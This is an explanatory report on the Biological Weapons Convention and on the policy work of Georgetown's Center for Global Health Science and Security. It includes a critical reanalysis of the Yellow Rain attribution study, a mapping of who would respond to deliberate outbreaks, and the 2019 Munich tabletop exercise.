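# Georgetown's Center for Global Health Science and Security: work on biological weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention and biosecurity policy

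## What does the Biological Weapons Convention require, and how did Georgetown come to work on it?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is an international treaty that bans biological weapons, which are disease-causing organisms or toxins developed or kept to harm people, animals or plants. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. No earlier multilateral treaty had banned a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. The Center for Global Health Science and Security at Georgetown University, in Washington, DC, mostly studies how countries prepare for epidemics of any kind. It also studies what would happen if someone started an epidemic on purpose, which the Center calls a deliberate biological event. The treaty makes such an act illegal but contains very little about who would do what in response, and the Center's work on deliberate events has focused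 mainly on that gap.

### What the treaty bans and promises

*Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes the treaty as a supplement to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibited only the use of biological weapons. A country could sign the Protocol and keep stockpiling them. The BWC bans stockpiling and the other steps that come before use.

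Article I defines the ban by purpose and does not list forbidden germs. Members promise never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification, or any equipment for delivering them as weapons. A vaccine maker can therefore lawfully hold a dangerous pathogen, and a defence ministry can study one to protect its soldiers, but the same material becomes illegal if the holder intends to attack someone with it. This wording keeps the ban broad as biology changes, but it also makes violations hard to detect from outside, because the difference between a lawful programme and an unlawful one is largely intent.

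Under other articles, members must destroy or convert any weapons they have, avoid helping anyone else acquire them, and pass any national laws needed to carry out the ban. The treaty binds governments, so it applies to a terrorist group or a lone scientist only through the national laws that Article IV requires.

UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) lists 189 member states. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Biological weapons and health security threats* gives a total of 190, but the UN figure is probably right, since Comoros became the 188th member in February 2025 and only Kiribati has joined since. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed without ratifying, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. Money is unlikely to be keeping them out, as Eritrea's estimated share of the treaty's costs would be $21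 and Israel's $11,922.

Three further articles come up again and again in the Center's work.

Under Article VI, a member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, and every member promises to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. All five permanent members of the Council belong to the BWC and each can veto a Council decision, so the article is of little use against any of them or against a state that one of them protects.

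Under Article VII, if the Security Council decides that a violation has put a member in danger, the other members undertake to assist it. This is usually read as humanitarian rather than military help. Jean Pascal Zanders, a disarmament researcher, found in Arms Control Law's *The Meaning of ‘Emergency Assistance’* that no procedure exists for activating the article, and that members have never settled what part the Security Council, the Secretary-General, the treaty's support staff or its three depositary governments (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) would play.

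Under Article X, members agree to join in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for the peaceful use of biology, and to avoid holding back one another's economic or technological development. UNODA tells governments outside the treaty that this is one of the benefits of joining. It may well be the main benefit for a poor country that worries more about cholera than about germ warfare.

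### What the treaty lacks

In 1997, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical facilities and investigates alleged attacks. The BWC has no equivalent body. No one inspects members' laboratories for compliance, and the treaty has no staff of its own to investigate when one member accuses another.

In the 1990s, governments began negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the treaty, but the talks stopped in 2001. A working group of members took up the subject again in 2023, with verification and Article VII on its agenda.

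In the meantime, members rely on sharing information with each other. Under a 1986 decision, they are supposed to file an annual report, called a "confidence-building measure", on matters such as high-security laboratories, biodefence research, unusual outbreaks and vaccine plants. As of September 2025, the record for a single year was 113 reports, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological … Weapons* (2025). Even in that year, about two in five members sent nothing, and no treaty body audits the reports that members file.

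The Implementation Support Unit is the nearest thing the BWC has to an organisation. It sits in UNODA's Geneva branch, and the treaty's members pay for it. It organises meetings, collects the annual reports, encourages more states to join and runs a database that matches requests for assistance with offers. It cannot investigate anything or run a response to an outbreak. Members created it in 2006 with three staff and agreed in 2022 to add a fourth. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), which publishes daily reports from the treaty's meetings, reported from a briefing by the Unit that each five-yearly Review Conference has to decide whether the Unit continues.

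Richard Guthrie, who has written those daily reports since 2006, argues in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the BWC has had a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many commentators feared, even though it lacks both institutions and formal verification. How much credit the treaty deserves is hard to establish, because nobody can observe the half-century without it. Its weakness seems most serious once somebody has broken the ban and people are falling ill. A shared norm can hold for decades with almost no staff, but it is not much help at that point, and Cameron, Katz and colleagues (2019) judged in *A Spreading Plague* that the BWC did not have the resources to support an international response.

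### Two instruments outside the treaty

Some of what is missing exists elsewhere in the UN system, in the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which the General Assembly established in 1987 to investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. Any UN member state can report an allegation, and the Secretary-General can then send a fact-finding team to the site and report the results to all member states. UNODA's *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* describes it as the only international mechanism for investigating the alleged use of biological weapons.

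The Mechanism has no standing team, so UNODA would have to assemble an investigation at short notice from a roster of experts and laboratories that governments have nominated. Its mandate, with the Geneva Protocol and customary law as its legal basis, covers only the use of weapons. A suspicion that a country is secretly building a stockpile would go back to the BWC's own consultations or to the Security Council. The Mechanism is also subject to politics. In October 2026, Russia and 17 other countries called on the Secretary-General to review it, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026).

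The other instrument, the International Health Regulations (IHR), comes from public health. These binding World Health Organization (WHO) rules oblige countries to maintain the ability to detect, assess, report and respond to outbreaks that could cross borders. WHO must run a global early-warning system and coordinate the international response, and it can declare a public health emergency of international concern. The rules cover 196 countries, including Israel and Egypt, which are outside the BWC. WHO's *International Health Regulations* applies the duty to notify whatever the origin or source of the event, so a government must report a deliberate outbreak just as it would a natural one. The Regulations give WHO no role in identifying who was responsible. An amended text has applied to 182 of the 196 countries since September 2025.

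### Health security and biosecurity

The division between those two instruments matches the one between two professions, health security and biosecurity. Health security means readiness for any outbreak, which requires surveillance, laboratories, trained staff, plans and money. Biosecurity means preventing the misuse of biology by guarding dangerous pathogens, policing research or deterring attackers. Health security specialists tend to come from medicine and epidemiology and to answer to health ministries, while biosecurity specialists more often come from defence, intelligence or arms control.

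A deliberate outbreak belongs to both. Patients need diagnosis and treatment however they caught the disease, and most of the response would look like the response to any epidemic. But a blood sample that a doctor needs for diagnosis is also evidence, and an intelligence service may have useful information about the pathogen that it does not want to share with WHO. The Center's *Responding to Deliberate Biological Events* says that the criminal nature of the event may hinder or alter the standard work of outbreak control. It adds that lead agencies have fairly straightforward responsibilities in a nuclear or radiological attack, whereas many international bodies have a full or partial mandate in a biological one.

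Health workers may also be dealing with an attack without knowing it. In 1984 members of a religious group in Oregon contaminated salad bars at ten restaurants, hoping to keep voters away from a local election, and 751 people fell ill. The authorities learned of the group's role only a year later, during an unrelated investigation.

### Rebecca Katz's route to the treaty

The Oregon case appears in *Biological Weapons* (Katz, 2001), an early paper that Rebecca Katz, who now directs the Center, wrote as a graduate student at Princeton. She argued that defence against a biological attack depends on an effective public health system, and that money spent on such a system would pay off even if no attack came. Chyba (2002) similarly argued that many of the core measures in a sound biological security strategy would benefit public health anyway. Katz's paper is about the United States and bases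 its argument on American hospitals and health departments. Its historical survey mentions the BWC as the treaty that the United States signed after giving up its own weapons programme.

Katz came to the subject by accident. *Rebecca Katz*, a profile in *The Lancet* (Lane, 2019), describes how she went to southern India as a maternal health volunteer, came home with brucellosis, and read everything she could find about the bacterium that causes it. She learned that the American weapons programme of the 1950s had developed the bacterium as a potential weapon. After a master's degree at Yale, she went to Princeton for a doctorate on health and security, and handed in a research report on the subject on 10 September 2001. The attacks of the next day and the anthrax letters that followed brought sudden interest and money to the field. A summer internship at the Defense Intelligence Agency then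 gave her access to documents on "yellow rain", an alleged use of toxin weapons in the late 1970s and early 1980s. She wrote her dissertation on it, finishing in 2005.

By then she was already working for the State Department. Georgetown University's *Rebecca Katz* lists her as a consultant there from 2004 to 2019 on the BWC, pandemic influenza and disease surveillance. For ten of those years she also taught at George Washington University, and from 2007 much of her research was on the IHR. She returned to the State Department from January 2021 to December 2024 as a senior adviser on the global COVID-19 response and global health security, according to Atlantic Council's *Rebecca Katz*.

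Little public detail is available about what she did for the US delegation. Georgetown University's *Biological Weapons Convention* describes more than 15 years of work on the treaty, mainly supporting the delegation as a public health expert. Lane attributes the job offer to her ability to combine epidemiology with intelligence. Neither account names a position she helped to draft or a negotiation she influenced.

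American policy linked her two subjects during those years. In December 2009, Tauscher (2009), the under secretary of state for arms control, praised the chairman of the BWC's annual meeting for his efforts to improve international disease surveillance under the treaty, in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation and Bioterrorism*. Katz may have contributed to that policy, but crediting her with any of it would be a guess. Her early publications do not show whether she did. They connect biological weapons with public health, as the 2001 paper does, which is a broader claim than an argument about how the BWC and the IHR should fit together.

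### The Center and its money

Georgetown recruited Katz in mid-2016, along with her research partner, the microbiologist Julie Fischer, and several colleagues from George Washington University. Katz and Fischer led the Center when it opened that September. "Essentially we are a policy shop," Katz told Lane. The Center's early staff included a virologist and a disease ecologist. A later description by the Center, reposted on the database LittleSis, also lists epidemiology, demography, economics, finance, statistics and law.

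Biological weapons were not prominent in the plan. Georgetown University Medical Center's announcement, *GUMC Launches Center for Global Health Science and Security* (2016), listed seven focus areas, most of them about helping countries detect and manage outbreaks. The seventh was training to respond to biological threats, and the BWC did not appear.

A private grant made biological weapons a higher priority for the Center. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a programme on global catastrophic risks, recommended $3.5 million over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security* (2017), the Center had until then relied mainly on US government contracts for particular training and capacity-building projects. The grant's first listed aim was to improve the international community's capacity to respond to biological attacks,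 and the funder expected it to free slightly over half of the core staff's time for research on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. The funder also wanted to build up expertise outside government. The Center was an odd choice for that purpose, because its director continued to advise the US delegation until 2019, while the Center was presenting proposals to the treaty's members. Those proposals therefore had an author who knew how the meetings worked, but they did not come entirely from outside government.

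Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, and Open Philanthropy funded the exercise that the Center and its partners held in Munich in 2019. Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center totalled about $7.1 million by March 2020. Most of this was general support, and the published descriptions do not show how much of it paid for work on deliberate outbreaks. The last award, $2.4 million over two years, was partly for work on deliberate events, and Open Philanthropy labelled it an "exit grant".

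## Can an alleged attack be proved years later? Rebecca Katz's study of Yellow Rain

Refugees from Laos and Cambodia said that in the late 1970s and early 1980s aircraft dropped a substance on them, known as Yellow Rain, that sickened many people and killed some. The United States accused the Soviet Union of sponsoring the attacks. If the substance was a toxin, its use broke the BWC, which was then only a few years old.

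Katz studied the case in her Princeton dissertation, *Yellow rain revisited* (Katz, 2005). She and her supervisor, Burton Singer, then published a shorter analysis, *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (Katz and Singer, 2007). They wanted to reach a verdict on this allegation and find a general method for judging others like it.

### The accusation and the bees

Many of the Hmong, a highland people of Laos, had fought on the American side in the Indochina wars. After the United States left in 1975, Laotian and Vietnamese forces attacked their villages, and tens of thousands fled to Thailand, where they told American diplomats about poison from the air. Resistance fighters in Cambodia and Afghanistan gave similar accounts. Hmong witnesses said the material smelled like gunpowder or hot peppers and left sticky yellow spots on leaves and roofs (Tucker 2001). Reported symptoms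 included vomiting, diarrhoea, blisters and difficulty breathing, with internal bleeding in the worst cases.

In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced that the poison was a group of toxins called trichothecenes, which certain moulds produce naturally. The government relied mainly on a University of Minnesota laboratory, which had reported traces of the toxins in samples from alleged attack sites and in the blood and urine of alleged victims.

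The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson became the main critic of this claim. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes how evidence against it emerged. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, examined a sample of the yellow material under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries later examined at least 100 of the yellow spots and powders, and every one consisted mainly of pollen. American officials replied that the weapon's makers had added pollen to help the poison stay in the lungs. But Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia. She also found that no two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf, whereas a weapon made in a Soviet factory should have been far more uniform.

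Thomas Seeley, a bee expert at Yale, thought the spots were bee droppings. In March 1984 he, Meselson and a Thai colleague saw wild honeybees in northern Thailand leave their nests together and defecate in flight, too high to be seen easily. The shower lasted several minutes and left hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. Villagers in the Chinese province of Jiangsu had seen similar showers in 1976, and some of them had also concluded that aircraft were spraying poison.

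Bee droppings are harmless as far as anyone knows, so they explain the yellow material but not the illness. Meselson and Robinson attribute the illness to ordinary disease, blast injuries, smoke and riot-control agents such as tear gas, all of which were plausible in a war zone.

### How Katz and Singer weighed the evidence

Katz and Singer had material that earlier writers lacked. In response to a Freedom of Information Act request, the Defense Intelligence Agency had declassified 8,529 pages, including medical records, laboratory reports and diplomatic cables. They also used more than 800 published documents and interviews with 48 people, 20 of whom had worked on the original investigations. From these sources they collected details of 766 alleged attacks between 1975 and 1985.

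They sorted the evidence into 12 blocks, such as autopsy results or interviews with Hmong refugees, and gave each block a trust score, which they called its "veritas rank". The score is the sum of two numbers. The first, from 1 to 3, is higher when there is less risk of distortion, for instance from faulty memory or measurement error. The second, from 1 to 4, is higher when deception or bad reasoning is less likely. A total of 6 or 7 means high trust, 4 or 5 medium, and 2 or 3 low.

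Next they set out three hypotheses: someone used chemical or toxin weapons intentionally, the events had natural causes, or people made the events up, through confusion or for political gain. They judged how strongly each block supported each hypothesis. A strong association earned 10, 8 or 4 points, depending on whether trust in the block was high, medium or low. A medium association earned 8, 6 or 2, and a weak one earned 4, 2 or 0. A block with no bearing on a hypothesis did not count toward that hypothesis's average.

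The points below are based on the published ratings of Katz and Singer, who split intelligence reports into two entries. Two other blocks, on the conduct of the investigation and on sampling methods, get no points because they support no hypothesis by themselves.

| Evidence | Trust | Intentional use | Natural causes | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | High | Medium, 8 | Medium, 8 | Medium, 8 |
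| Medical records | Medium | Strong, 8 | Weak, 2 | None |
| Attack data | Medium | Strong, 8 | None | None |
| Autopsies | High | Medium, 8 | Medium, 8 | None |
| Intelligence from human sources | Low | Strong, 4 | None | Weak, 0 |
| Intercepts and imagery | High | Strong, 10 | None | Weak, 4 |
| Evidence of a Soviet link | Medium | Strong, 8 | None | None |
| Similarities between countries | Medium | Strong, 8 | Weak, 2 | Weak, 2 |
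| Open-source reports | Medium | Medium, 6 | Medium, 6 | Weak, 2 |
| Hmong interviews | Medium | Strong, 8 | Medium, 6 | Weak, 2 |
| Investigator interviews | Medium | Strong, 8 | Medium, 6 | None |
| Average | | 84/11 = 7.64 | 38/7 = 5.43 | 18/6 = 3.00 |

Intentional use was clearly the best-supported explanation. Finally, Katz and Singer checked this result against epidemiology's standard guidelines for inferring a cause. They thought the evidence met several of them, including timing and biological plausibility, but they had trouble applying others because nobody knew what the agent was or how many people had been exposed to it.

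They concluded that attackers had used lethal chemical or toxin compounds in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. They could not identify the compounds, their source or the intent behind their use. A poison gas would have violated the Geneva Protocol, but only a toxin would have violated the BWC as well, so even if the analysis is correct, it does not show that anyone broke the BWC.

### What the scores depend on

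Katz and Singer tried their method on the 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and it correctly pointed to an accident at a biological weapons facility. It also identified the right culprits in Sherlock Holmes stories and episodes of the television series *Law and Order*. These are weak tests, because the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak was already known and detective stories are written so that the clues lead to the culprit. Katz and Singer admit that the analyst's bias can greatly affect the result, but they argue that the method makes every judgement visible, so a critic can change one and see how the result changes.

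The following calculations take up that invitation using Katz and Singer's points system, but Katz and Singer did not publish them. If a sceptic gives every block of evidence a low trust rank, intentional use still comes first, with 3.45 points to 1.43 for natural causes and 0.33 for fabrication. No combination of trust ranks puts natural causes ahead, and the closest they can come is 0.42 points behind. On every block that intentional use shares with a rival explanation, Katz and Singer gave intentional use an equal or stronger association, and a stronger association always earns more points. Lowering trust in those blocks therefore cannot put the rival ahead on them.

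Toxicology makes little difference to the result, although most of the public argument was about it. All three hypotheses score 8 points on it, and leaving it out widens the lead of intentional use over natural causes from 2.21 points to 2.60.

Changing the associations can reverse the result. A sceptic who agrees with Meselson about the witnesses and the symptoms could easily swap the ratings of intentional use and natural causes on three blocks (medical records, Hmong interviews and investigator interviews). Natural causes would then score higher, 6.86 to 6.73. The scores therefore mostly reflect how Katz and Singer read the evidence, and they provide little independent support for that reading.

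The blocks also overlap, because the attack data came partly from interviews and the comparison between countries relied heavily on what refugees and fighters reported. If that testimony is unreliable, several blocks fail together, but they are counted as separate support in the averages.

The paper also suggested that information extraction, a branch of AI that pulls facts out of text, might eventually help with such large collections of documents.

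### The laboratory results

Meselson and Robinson argue that the Minnesota findings were probably false positives. The laboratory had worked with substantial amounts of the same toxins for years and was now looking for traces as small as a few parts per billion, so a little contamination could have produced a positive result. A US Army laboratory found no trichothecenes in 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks, and Porton Down found none in about 70 environmental and biomedical samples. Neither laboratory found the toxin in portions of the sample in which Minnesota had reported its highest level, 143 parts per million.

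American intelligence analysts answered that the toxin had broken down before the later tests. Meselson and Robinson reply that the pure toxins are stable, and that they know of no experiment showing such a breakdown under the laboratories' storage conditions. The toxin does disappear quickly inside the body, which is a different problem for the American case. In US Army experiments on monkeys, a blood test for the main breakdown product was useful for only about six hours after exposure. Most refugees had walked out of Laos and gave blood weeks after the alleged attacks.

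Chester Mirocha, who ran the Minnesota laboratory, stood by his results. He told The Harvard Crimson that the bee findings were irrelevant because the leaves on which he had found toxins lacked the yellow spots. Katz and Singer also note that some samples with toxin contained no pollen. But Meselson and Robinson describe the sample with Minnesota's highest reading as yellow material containing pollen, so Mirocha's explanation does not apply to all of his positive results.

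The most serious problem for Katz and Singer concerns the controls, people whom investigators sampled because they had not reported an attack. Katz and Singer state that every control sample in the US investigation was negative, and that 26 of the 146 alleged victims whose samples were analysed tested positive. But Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 government report that lists 24 of 146 controls as positive.

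The two figures of 146 seem to match by coincidence, since they count different people. Katz and Singer's 146 are all alleged victims, while the 146 in *Program Report* (Torian, 1987) are controls. Torian was on the staff of the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center, which had organised the testing. He reported positive results for 24 of the 146 controls (16%) and 40 of 142 alleged victims (28%).

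Different rules may explain why Katz and Singer counted 26 positive victims and Torian counted 40. Torian included anyone with either the toxin T-2 or its breakdown product, HT-2. The rules that Katz and Singer describe required both, in more than one specimen. A positive blood sample also had to be supported by a positive urine sample or a highly credible intelligence report of an attack. A control could hardly have met the intelligence condition, so these rules made it easier for a victim than for a control to count as positive. The rules might have excluded some of Torian's positive controls, even though the laboratory had found T-2 or HT-2 in their samples.

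Alleged victims tested positive more often than controls in Torian's data, and the gap is larger than chance would usually produce between two random groups. But the groups were not random, since more than half of the positive victims gave their samples in 1982, while the embassy collected over nine-tenths of the control samples in 1984 and 1985. Among people who tested positive, controls had a higher average level of HT-2 than alleged victims, at 58 parts per billion against 25. Torian also noticed that whenever one portion of a sample tested positive and a second was available, the second never confirmed the first. He still accepted the laboratory's results as reported, but concluded that they could not serve as evidence of toxin weapons, though they did not rule out their use.

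The specific American claim about trichothecenes looks very weak after this. Katz and Singer's conclusion does not quite depend on it, since they leave open which agent was used. But they ranked the toxicology as highly trustworthy partly because they believed the controls were clean.

### Whether the witnesses were reliable

Katz and Singer consider samples, medical records and testimony from before 1983 more reliable than later ones. They think that by 1983 refugees knew being a victim had advantages, and investigators had started looking for signs of attacks instead of checking refugees' reports against intelligence.

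Meselson and Robinson rank the two periods in the opposite order. In the early interviews, they say, interpreters picked out refugees who claimed to have witnessed attacks, and interviewers asked leading questions. A joint team from the State and Defense Departments did not begin to re-interview witnesses and question other people who had been in the same places until November 1983. One man who had said he saw an attack now said that others had told him about it. A resistance leader who had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos were alleged to have happened had seen no sign of any. After two years, the team reported that the information on Laos was too incomplete or implausible to support conclusions.

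Better interviewing is the more convincing reason for the change, though attacks could also have stopped by then, as American analysts argued. Refugees' knowledge of the possible rewards might explain new false claims after 1983, but it does not explain why people withdrew earlier ones.

The matches between testimony and intelligence have a similar weakness. Katz and Singer found that refugee reports from 1979 to 1982 agreed with other intelligence, including known battles and flight paths, more than 60% of the time. However, when the joint team asked three neighbouring families about one alleged attack, the families could not agree on its date to within four months. One Hmong woman said that planes flew over her village every two or three days. Because dates were so vague and flights so frequent, some reports would match by chance, and Katz and Singer do not estimate how many.

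Evidence from the other side of the war was also thin. A Laotian pilot who defected said he had fired rockets he believed contained poison, but a US Air Force pilot who interviewed him again thought this very unlikely. Nobody recovered a chemical munition in Laos or Cambodia. A retired CIA officer recalled that hundreds of Vietnamese prisoners and defectors had said nothing to suggest the use of such weapons.

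### Katz's replies and the Hmong response

Meselson had expected to help supervise Katz's dissertation. In a letter to Princeton, Meselson (2006) wrote that Katz, Singer and a Defense Intelligence Agency official had asked for his help at a meeting in 2002. He offered his archive and commented on Katz's draft prospectus. She then sent a fuller version, which listed him as a proposed member of her dissertation committee, but he heard nothing more until he saw the finished dissertation. He objected that the declassified papers had come mainly, and perhaps entirely, from the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center, whose own work was in dispute. Katz apparently did not receive Torian's report. Her dissertation also called the British view unclear, although a former senior scientist at Porton Down had told Parliament in 2003 that British scientists were never convinced.

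This is a fair objection to the selection of evidence, and it holds even if Katz acted in good faith. The 2007 paper also discloses her consulting work for the State Department, which had made the original accusation. The paper repeats that all controls were negative, although Meselson's letter had cited Torian's report a year earlier. Katz and Singer may not have seen the report itself.

*Ignorance as Bias* (Hillmer and Yang, 2017) reports Singer's answer that he and Katz had wanted Meselson on the committee but found him more interested in defending his own ideas than in assessing new evidence. Singer added that Meselson could have analysed the same medical records and published a refutation, but never did. In their 2008 chapter, Meselson and Robinson answer much of the American case but do not reanalyse those records or Katz and Singer's scores.

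Katz told Hillmer in 2008 that the bee theory was "at some levels just really ridiculous", mostly because it did not address all the evidence. She accepted that the showers of bee droppings were real, but said they had nothing to do with the reported sickness and deaths. In the 2007 paper, she and Singer objected that bees could not account for toxin in biomedical samples or for the alleged attacks in Afghanistan, where such showers are not known to occur.

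These replies would rebut a theory that relies on bees alone, but Meselson and Robinson explain the deaths and the laboratory findings separately. Afghanistan is a gap in their account, and they conclude only for Laos and Cambodia that nobody used such weapons, apart from riot-control agents. However, only 69 of the 766 alleged attacks were in Afghanistan, and the American field team that visited neighbouring Pakistan in 1985 could not reach a scientifically sound conclusion about Afghanistan.

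The dispute reached a wider public in 2012, when the American radio programme *Radiolab* interviewed Eng Yang, a Hmong man who described himself as a survivor of Yellow Rain. The presenters pressed him with the bee explanation and called his account hearsay, and many listeners were angry at how they had treated him. The programme broadcast, but did not translate, his remark that the Hmong harvested honey and knew what bee droppings looked like. Hillmer and Yang criticise the programme for ignoring Katz's research, but they are agnostic about what happened and want further study. Hillmer, who discloses that he helped to arrange the interview, regretted doing so.

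Hillmer and Yang also argue that nobody scientifically linked the bees to what the Hmong experienced. This goes too far, because refugees handed in samples that matched bee droppings, and some who said they had witnessed attacks identified droppings on leaves as the poison. Hmong views also differed. The leader of the largest refugee camp told the American team that he did not know whether the stories came from chemical warfare or from bees, and wanted them to find out.

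Katz offered to write a book chapter with her critic, Meselson, in an email sent a week before his letter to Princeton (*BW Attribution Project*, Katz, 2006). She told him that she still believed in some kind of attack, "even if not T2". She thought many of the lessons for future investigations were the same whoever was right. The resulting book, edited by Clunan, Lavoy and Martin (2008), has two chapters on Yellow Rain, one of them by Meselson and Robinson.

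The two sides agree on much of what went wrong. Katz and Singer list missing records of who had handled the samples, too few human controls and a lack of data on how much toxin occurred naturally in the region. Meselson and Robinson ask for cross-checked interviews and confirmation by an independent laboratory. Investigators can do these things only while witnesses are available and samples are fresh. This is also the practical case for the standing UN investigation team that the Center and its partners later recommended. The Yellow Rain tests cannot be repeated because the samples from the American investigation have been destroyed. Katz and Singer thought only credible testimony, perhaps from a former Soviet or Vietnamese officer, could still settle the question.

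## Who would lead the response to a deliberate outbreak?

Health workers would do mostly the same medical work in a deliberate outbreak as in a natural one, but under different conditions. *Mapping stakeholders and policies in response to deliberate biological events* (Katz, Graeden and colleagues, 2018) describes several of these conditions. Responders would need more protection and perhaps different life insurance. Investigators gathering evidence could keep medical teams out of places they needed to reach, withhold data and change the chain of command.

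Participants in a workshop described in the Stimson Center's *Report of a Workshop on Preparing for Biological Weapons Investigations* (2026) warned that public health measures by first responders may hinder investigators by destroying or altering evidence.

As in Oregon in 1984, health workers might not know at first that the outbreak was deliberate. Wilton Park's *Responding to deliberate biological release* (2017), the report of a meeting at a British government conference centre, points out that aid workers would probably arrive before anyone suspected an attack, and might contain the disease before one was confirmed. If people did suspect an attack earlier, some charities might have to stop work because they could not insure or evacuate their staff. Local people might also find it hard to tell foreign soldiers providing medical care from soldiers who had come to fight. So the organisation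 that leads the response at first may not be suited to leading it a few weeks later.

### The map of who is responsible for what

The Wilton Park meeting in September 2017 followed one the year before on lessons from the West African Ebola epidemic for a deliberate event. Participants agreed that no international organisation had the lead on deliberate releases, although a great many would be involved, and asked for a visual map of all the organisations and their mandates. Aurelia Attal-Juncqua wrote the report of the meeting and was then one of the Georgetown researchers who made the map.

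Katz and colleagues searched academic databases and the websites of international organisations for documents that gave anyone a role in responding to a suspected attack on people. They counted many kinds of document as policies, from treaties and Security Council resolutions to the charter of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. They found 56 policies and 52 organisations or groups, which they call stakeholders.

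The researchers then laid out a timeline of an imaginary outbreak, from the first cases to recovery. They linked each policy to the event that would trigger it and to the stakeholders that would have to act on it. They sorted the stakeholders' roles into four sectors: public health and medicine, humanitarian aid, safety and security, and governance and policy. Users of the online version can click through the timeline and see who would have a mandate at each point.

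Early on, the affected country's ministries would do most of the coordinating. More policies apply at the first suspicion of an attack than at any other point. Once investigators confirm the attack, the balance shifts from health organisations towards those concerned with governance. WHO and the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA) have especially many mandates, but WHO's role in security is very limited. Security bodies tend to have no other role, so they barely overlap with those that treat patients or deliver aid.

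The main finding was that no organisation has a clear coordinating role throughout the response and no policy covers all of it. This confirmed what people at Wilton Park already believed. UN staff in the BWC's Implementation Support Unit agreed, writing around 2020 that there was no lead organisation for a major deliberate outbreak. The Global Partnership, a group of governments that funds work against weapons of mass destruction, published their account.

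Katz and colleagues suggested filling the gap by revising existing guidance. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee, a forum of UN agencies and aid organisations, could give authority to one UN body, such as UNODA. Alternatively, a new edition of the Health Cluster Guide, a handbook for health work in humanitarian emergencies, could cover deliberate events. Either change would be quicker than negotiating a treaty. But police forces and intelligence services would have little reason to follow humanitarian guidance, and the widest gap on the map is between security organisations and humanitarian or health ones.

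The study has other limits, most of which its authors state. They did not analyse how stakeholders funded their work, how overlapping or conflicting policies would affect relations between them, or what military, political and economic action governments might take in parallel. The last omission is serious because a government that thinks a neighbour has attacked it may care more about retaliating than coordinating with WHO.

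Counting mandates also does not measure capacity. In the study's diagrams, a stakeholder appears larger if more documents give it a role, whatever its staff or budget. The 56 policies include Security Council Resolution 1540, on keeping weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups, and three later resolutions that mainly extended the life of the committee overseeing it. The map is therefore a good guide to who is supposed to be involved, but it cannot show who would provide doctors, laboratories or aircraft.

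### The Munich exercise

On 14 February 2019, the eve of the Munich Security Conference, the Center ran a tabletop exercise on this problem with people who had held some of the relevant jobs. In a tabletop exercise, participants discuss what they would do as a fictional crisis unfolds. The Center's main partners were the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, and the Center for Global Development, a think tank.

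The crisis began in Vestia, an invented country with a weak central government, where an international military coalition was helping to contain an insurgency. An unusual and very deadly outbreak appeared in an area that a terrorist organisation had recently left, and cases soon reached Europe and the United States. WHO declared an international emergency, and Vestia's prime minister asked the UN Secretary-General to investigate a possible attack. A terrorist group then claimed responsibility, and intelligence reports linked it to a possible state sponsor. In the version on the web page for NTI's *Tabletop Exercise for Senior Global Leaders on International Response* (2019), evidence pointed to groups in a neighbouring country, and the Security Council called an emergency meeting.

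The organisers modelled the scenario on two real crises, the use of chemical weapons in Syria and the Ebola epidemics. The 18 participants were current and former senior leaders, including two former heads of UNODA, a former UN humanitarian chief, a former head of the OPCW and the director of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research foundation. Two more were NTI's own co-chairs. The published list includes nobody then working at WHO, OCHA or UNODA, the three bodies whose work a coordinator would have to bring together.

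Cameron and colleagues, who organised the exercise, report the arguments without naming the speakers, because the discussion was held under the Chatham House Rule. They describe three main disputes.

All participants agreed that WHO would probably lead the health response but would be unable to handle the political and security problems. Some wanted the UN to choose a permanent facilitator outside WHO in advance. They argued that national governments would quickly be overwhelmed, and that an envoy appointed during a crisis would have to start without staff or plans. They also thought a permanent post might deter attackers. Others preferred to wait to choose a leader until the nature of the event was clear. They feared that a new official with operational powers would confuse agencies that already had roles.

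The UN's temporary Ebola mission of 2014, which critics called ineffective, gives some support to both sides. The UN had to improvise it during the epidemic, which supports planning ahead. But the mission also added a new structure to the agencies already at work, which the opponents wanted to avoid. The claim about deterrence is harder to believe, since an attacker willing to risk military retaliation is unlikely to worry much about a UN facilitator.

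Participants from health and humanitarian work generally thought that finding the culprit should come second to stopping the outbreak. Those from security thought it was vital to start investigating at once, because the attackers might strike again and knowing what they had done could help contain the disease. The security participants have the better argument about timing, since evidence deteriorates quickly, as the Yellow Rain case showed, and the health response itself may alter it. But the health participants are right that stopping the outbreak should take priority when both groups need the same hospital ward or aircraft, and investigators can start early without having first claim on either.

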